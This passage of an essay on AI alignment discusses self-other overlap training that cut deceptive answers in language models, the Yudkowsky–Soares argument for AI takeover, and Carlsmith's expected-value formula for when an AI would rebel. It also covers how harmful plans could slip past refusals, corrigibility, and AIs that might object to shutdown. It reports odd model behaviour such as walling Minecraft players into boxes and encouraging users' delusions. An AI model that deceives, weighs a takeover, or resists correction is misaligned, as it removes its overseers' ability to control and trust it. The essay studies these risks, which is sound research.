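If you have high energy and your partner has low energy, passing the food relieves 0.5 × 2.95, or about 1.5 units. It also carries a 10% chance that you go low yourself, an expected loss of about 0.3 units, so passing is worthwhile. If you are both low, eating relieves 2.95 units and passing relieves half as much, so you eat first.

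Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent, with 20 runs each. Agents that could observe only their own state almost never shared. Agents that could also observe the partner's energy level, but whose reward didn't depend on it, didn't share either. Agents penalized for the partner's discomfort shared reliably, and those that could also observe its energy level passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it. The pattern was the same when the agents had to carry food along a corridor. In an open field, agents brought food to a partner that was too weak to move.

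The experiment neatly shows that knowing about another agent's need is different from caring about it, but the result was predictable. Yoshida and Man had already worked out that an agent rewarded only for its own energy always does best by eating. In practice, agents shared food when their reward also depended on the other agent's energy, and seeing the other's need did not lead to sharing without that reward.

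In a further test, the agents could no longer read each other's energy directly. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers computed from its energy by a fixed formula. An agent could learn how expressions relate to energy by comparing its own, then use what it learned to interpret its partner's expressions. Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar when it uses predictors trained on a person's own injuries to recognize a friend's pain.

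In the corridor, agents that both saw and felt the partner's state kept the pair alive for about 2,800 steps if they had learned the key and about 1,200 if they hadn't. Agents that only saw the partner's state kept the pair alive for about 340 steps. Yoshida and Man can't fully explain why agents with an untrained key, which felt only a meaningless reading, did so much better than agents that felt nothing.

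This method depends on both agents having the same formula for expressions. A person and an AI don't share one, so an AI that used itself as a model for reading people could badly misread them. The agents also couldn't fake an expression or change a partner's, which removed the incentive to falsify the measure.

### Making the self and others overlap

Another approach is to change how a model represents other people instead of rewarding what it does to them. Brain activity for one's own pain and for other people's pain tends to be more similar in extreme altruists, such as people who donate a kidney to a stranger, and less similar in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to produce a similar overlap between self and other in language models.

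In Carauleanu and colleagues' test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a valuable object and another a cheap one, and only the model knows which is which. The model and Bob both want to steal the valuable object. When Bob asks where it is, the model's answer counts as deception if it sends him to the room with the cheap one.

The researchers trained the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in who was involved. In one sentence, the model planned to steal an item and had to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob planned to steal it and the model had to recommend a room to Bob. They measured the model's internal activity at one layer for both sentences and used gradient descent to reduce the average squared difference between the two. This training signal depends only on the model's internal activity, not its answer, so it isn't behaviorist,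 but it isn't a reward either.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | After an instruction to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Each figure for overlap training is an average over five training runs, with 250 test questions for each. General ability hardly changed in Mistral, the smallest model, and fell by about 5% in the other two. The effect carried over to a treasure-hunt story in the two larger models, which stopped deceiving entirely, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases. In a separate experiment, simple game-playing agents also became less deceptive after overlap training.

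Too much self-other overlap could leave a model unable to tell itself from others. Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this by asking where Bob believed an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Two of the models still answered every question correctly, and CalmeRys got 95% right.

The drop in deception is large, but it may not reflect anything like sympathy. A model that recommends a room to itself will choose the one with the valuable item. If training makes Bob's question produce the same internal activity as the model's own question, the model should name that room for Bob too, whether or not it has become more honest. In Byrnes's account, sympathy requires the brain to track whose pain it is and still find it unpleasant.

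Changing what Bob wants would help separate the two explanations. Suppose he asks for the cheap item, perhaps because it belonged to his grandmother, while the model's goal is still to get the valuable one. An honest model would send him to the room with the cheap item, but a model that had merely confused his goals with its own would send him to the room with the valuable one.

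## Whether safe AI needs human-like drives

Even if training on data can't reproduce human social drives, and AI systems therefore won't have human-like values, those systems might still be safe. A chess program has no human values, and people don't generally fear it. To conclude that data alone can't make a powerful AI safe, we also need a reason to think that a powerful AI without human-like values would do serious harm. Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

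### From strange motives to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. The world such an AI would like best is one that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could take over the world and get what it wants.
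4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, it will take over and create an almost worthless world.

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The AI in this argument doesn't hate anyone, but it would have little reason to keep people around because, according to *Resources for Chapter 5*, humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

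In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite odd AI behaviour as evidence of strange motives. In the video game Minecraft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling players into a small box to protect them. Chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, even though the same chatbots readily explain why doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these models to prehistoric people, whose appetites led them to have many children, but whose descendants invented birth control. But the Minecraft case could be a failure to understand what protecting someone involves. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a chatbot may lose track of what it knows after hours of conversation.

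Carlsmith complains that pessimists learn from such failures but not from the many cases in which models behave well in new situations. Suppose a model with good motives behaves well in 95% of unusual tests and one with strange motives in 90%. One failure then doubles the odds of strange motives, but 20 successes cut them by about two thirds. A commenter on his essay replied that an AI interested only in reward would also behave well while people could control it. If so, successes are much weaker evidence, but only for models capable of such caution.

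Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it would help much if an AI picked up some human values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so might repeat the same "best" day forever. An AI that wanted to preserve people might change them first, just as people might remove from nature the mosquitoes that kill children.

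In a simple model, whether a missing value is disastrous depends on how much the AI controls. A future's worth is the resources spent on happiness multiplied by those spent on novelty. People with 100 units would spend 50 on each, making the future worth 2,500. An AI that cares only about happiness would spend all 100 on it, making the future worth 0. If the AI controls just one unit and spends it on happiness, people can spend 49 of theirs on happiness and 50 on novelty, and the future is still worth 2,500.

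The result also depends on multiplying the two values. If they were added instead, the AI's future would be worth as much as the people's. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong values lead to disaster under extreme optimisation, but he hasn't seen a rigorous proof. He points out that the usual arguments would also imply disaster from small differences between people's values.

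### Refusing to take over

Carlsmith thinks AI motives may well turn out strange, but he sees some reason for hope in pretraining. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model has concepts of honesty and harm early in its training, so later training can build motives from them. By "human-like" motives, he means motives built from human concepts like these. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive if it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. His question is therefore different from whether an AI has social drives, and text could supply much of what he is looking for.

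Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument assumes an AI's motives must be exactly right. That may be true of what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, which shapes the whole future and accepts no correction, but developers don't have to build one. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions without "going rogue". He uses the term for resisting shutdown as well as taking over. He notes that even an AI with perfect values would probably take over, since power would help it do good.

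Whether an AI tries to take over depends on more than its ambition. We can put Carlsmith's considerations into a formula, with peaceful cooperation worth zero:

value of trying = *p* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* is how much the AI wants what power would bring, *F* is how much it minds failing, and *I* is its aversion to the act itself. If *A* is 10, *F* is 5 and *I* is 3, an attempt that is certain to succeed is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and the AI rebels. If the chance of success is 20%, the attempt is worth 2 − 4 − 3 = −5, and the AI doesn't rebel. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many motives will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. Carlsmith replies that such a motive is enough for a takeover only if the AI sees almost no downside to taking over. He therefore wants developers to restrict what AIs can do as well as shape what they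 want.

Risk aversion could have a similar effect. A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* recommended a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to train AIs that prefer safe rewards to gambles. Suppose an AI values *x* units of resources at 1 − e⁻ˣ, so that each extra unit matters less. A guaranteed payment of 5 units is worth 0.993, while an 80% chance of controlling everything is worth at most 0.8. The AI would take the payment, whatever it planned to do with the resources.

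Byrnes replied that this AI would also want to stop rival AIs from destroying it. In his example, the AI has a 50% chance of stopping a rival by rebelling, so giving people honest advice can be the better choice only if they would act on it successfully more than half the time.

Some AIs will still need long-term goals, such as making money for a company over ten years. For these, Carlsmith relies on motives that concern the AI's actions themselves rather than their outcomes. An agent with this kind of motive against lying won't lie now even if telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later, whereas an agent that wants to tell as few lies as possible would tell the one lie. Similarly, an AI that judges each action by whether it follows instructions will obey an order now even if obeying leads to its shutdown, which would keep it from following any later instructions.

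Carlsmith thinks such refusals can still work despite errors that would ruin a sovereign AI. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it actually meets, and in a way that leads it to seize power. People also disagree about what counts as a lie in far-fetched cases, yet they can trust each other in ordinary ones.

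He compares the task to recognising cats. An image recogniser can sort new photographs well without seeing cats as people do, though it might fail badly if used to find the most cat-like image possible. He thinks refusing to go rogue is more like sorting photographs, because the AI only needs to reject certain actions, not find the most honest action imaginable.

### Plans that get past a refusal

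The comparison with cats is weakest for an AI that also has an ambitious goal. An AI searching for the best way to make money, like one searching for whatever triggers a smile recogniser, will favour any harmful plan that its refusals miss. If its refusals block 99.9% of harmful plans and each miss is independent, the chance that at least one of ten harmful plans gets through is about 1%. With 10,000 harmful plans, about ten get through on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000.

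Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach, along with how strong to make the refusals. An AI with a weak aversion to lying will lie when enough is at stake, while one with an overwhelming aversion may be too cautious about lying by accident to be useful.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that if people keep rules in private largely because of the pride that comes from Approval Reward, an AI without that reward might learn rules only as an outer constraint, while its main planning still aimed at results. Another commenter, responding to *Foom & Doom 2*, compared a refusal without any concern for outcomes to disgust at picking up insects. Someone with this disgust will happily get another person to pick them up, and might choose to get rid of the feeling if it became a nuisance.

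This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that only social drives can support a refusal. Training that included ethical reasons made Claude behave better in situations unlike those it was trained on, while other training had much narrower effects. Nobody has tested whether refusals learned this way would hold in an AI that could easily take over.

Carlsmith expects his approach to work best for AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, and he hopes those AIs will help find a better one. At some point an AI will have its first real chance to go rogue, and developers can't fully reproduce that situation in tests beforehand. If the AI has been deceiving them, their earlier tests may be useless. He calls relying on strange motives in very powerful AIs "extremely scary".

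Human-likeness still matters to him because it makes an AI easier to predict. If we knew that an AI understood honesty as people do, we could better guess what it would do in a new case. His essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is about one kind of thinking where he considers human-likeness important.

### Human drives as a target

Copying human drives into AI would also copy their faults. In 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys into groups, supposedly by which of two painters they preferred. When the boys shared out money, they favoured their own group, and often accepted less for it to widen the gap with the other group. An AI with a similar drive might favour other AIs.

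Power makes the problem worse. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had people act as leaders who divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more ways to divide the money were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The experiment involved small sums in a laboratory, but there are many larger examples in history.

Byrnes agrees that developers shouldn't copy human drives wholesale. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he writes that a superintelligence that wanted admiration as people do might brainwash everyone into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. He also warns that human drives develop in a human body and culture, and might have different effects elsewhere. He now plans to study how innate differences between people lead to different personalities, since some people's motives would make much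 better models for an AI than others'.

Morality learned from culture and argument might be a better target. The reader who used the history of slavery against Byrnes would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen person. That reader wants developers to make AIs that are moved by ideas people reached through reasoning, such as concern for distant strangers. However, it isn't fair to compare the morality Claude shows in conversation with how people behave when they have power. Most people also sound better than they act, and nobody has seen how Claude would act with that much power.

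The case for keeping something like human drives is based on how people deal with unfamiliar questions, such as whether it is wrong to delete a digital copy of someone who has died. Byrnes expects a person to consider such a question from several angles and notice how each possibility feels. An AI without the drives behind those feelings might form a preference almost at random, or dislike everything unfamiliar and do nothing.

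The same reader replied that Claude Opus already reasons about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions drawn from similar cases in its pretraining data, people's discussions of morality, and later training on Claude's constitution. The reader also doubted that people handle new moral questions especially well. An ancient Egyptian would be appalled that we have stopped worshipping Ra, and we have no neutral way to show that our values are better.

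So a language model does have something to guide it, although further training can change that guide more easily than new ideas can change a person's distress at a friend's pain. But a lasting drive can also preserve a mistake, such as indifference to outsiders.

Byrnes's dilemma about when an AI should stop learning what counts as honest also applies to its values as a whole. Fixing them would prevent moral progress, but if they keep changing, nobody can predict what the AI will eventually want. He points out that humanity faces the same dilemma without AI. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the AI's values keep changing and rely on its foresight to protect the ones it considers important.

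### Three different aims

Much of this debate conflates three aims for an AI: having human-like values, having values that are good for humans, and being willing to let people correct it, which is often called corrigibility.

| Aim | Something that could meet it and still fail the others | How missing social drives threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like values | A vengeful person who would fight anyone trying to change their mind by force | Directly, unless training supplies a substitute |
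| Values that are good for humans | A benevolent AI with few human tastes that allows nobody to stop it | Only if concern for people needs human-like drives |
| Willingness to be corrected | An obedient AI in the hands of a tyrant | Indirectly, if lasting obedience needs something like Approval Reward |

The missing-drives argument is strongest against the aim of giving AI human-like values. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that if human values depend heavily on our evolutionary history, AIs will by default be less aligned with them than intelligent aliens. That comparison probably underrates language models, because although aliens would also have evolved, they would not have learned from human writing as the models do.

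Human-like values differ from values that are good for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI might satisfy all of people's apparent wishes, including wishes for spite and vengeance that they might otherwise have outgrown. An AI could also protect people's health and freedom without wanting friends or status of its own. The missing-drives argument counts against building such an AI only if no other training can reliably make an AI care about people.

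Yudkowsky and Soares think making an AI willing to be corrected is much more important than giving it exactly the right values, because people could then fix their mistakes. They also think this willingness would be hard to maintain, since an AI that lets people change its goals is worse at achieving the goals it has. Alexander defends the same aim in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* against critics who say an AI that doesn't resist retraining is easy to turn evil. The critics are right about that risk, so the safety of such an AI depends on the people who control it.

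Byrnes doubts that human drives would help much here. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he argues that AIs might flatter or brainwash people to win approval, and that even an AI that takes pride in being helpful might avoid telling people unwelcome truths, because few people consider persistent disagreement helpful. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested giving the AI the goal of keeping particular people in control, so that it would plan to support correction rather than evade it. The difficulty is training an AI to have that goal and not a close imitation of it.

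Some human drives would make an AI harder to correct. As Carlsmith notes, people generally resist being killed or brainwashed and don't like serving as instruments of someone else's will. An AI that shared their pride and their wish to go on living might object to shutdown.
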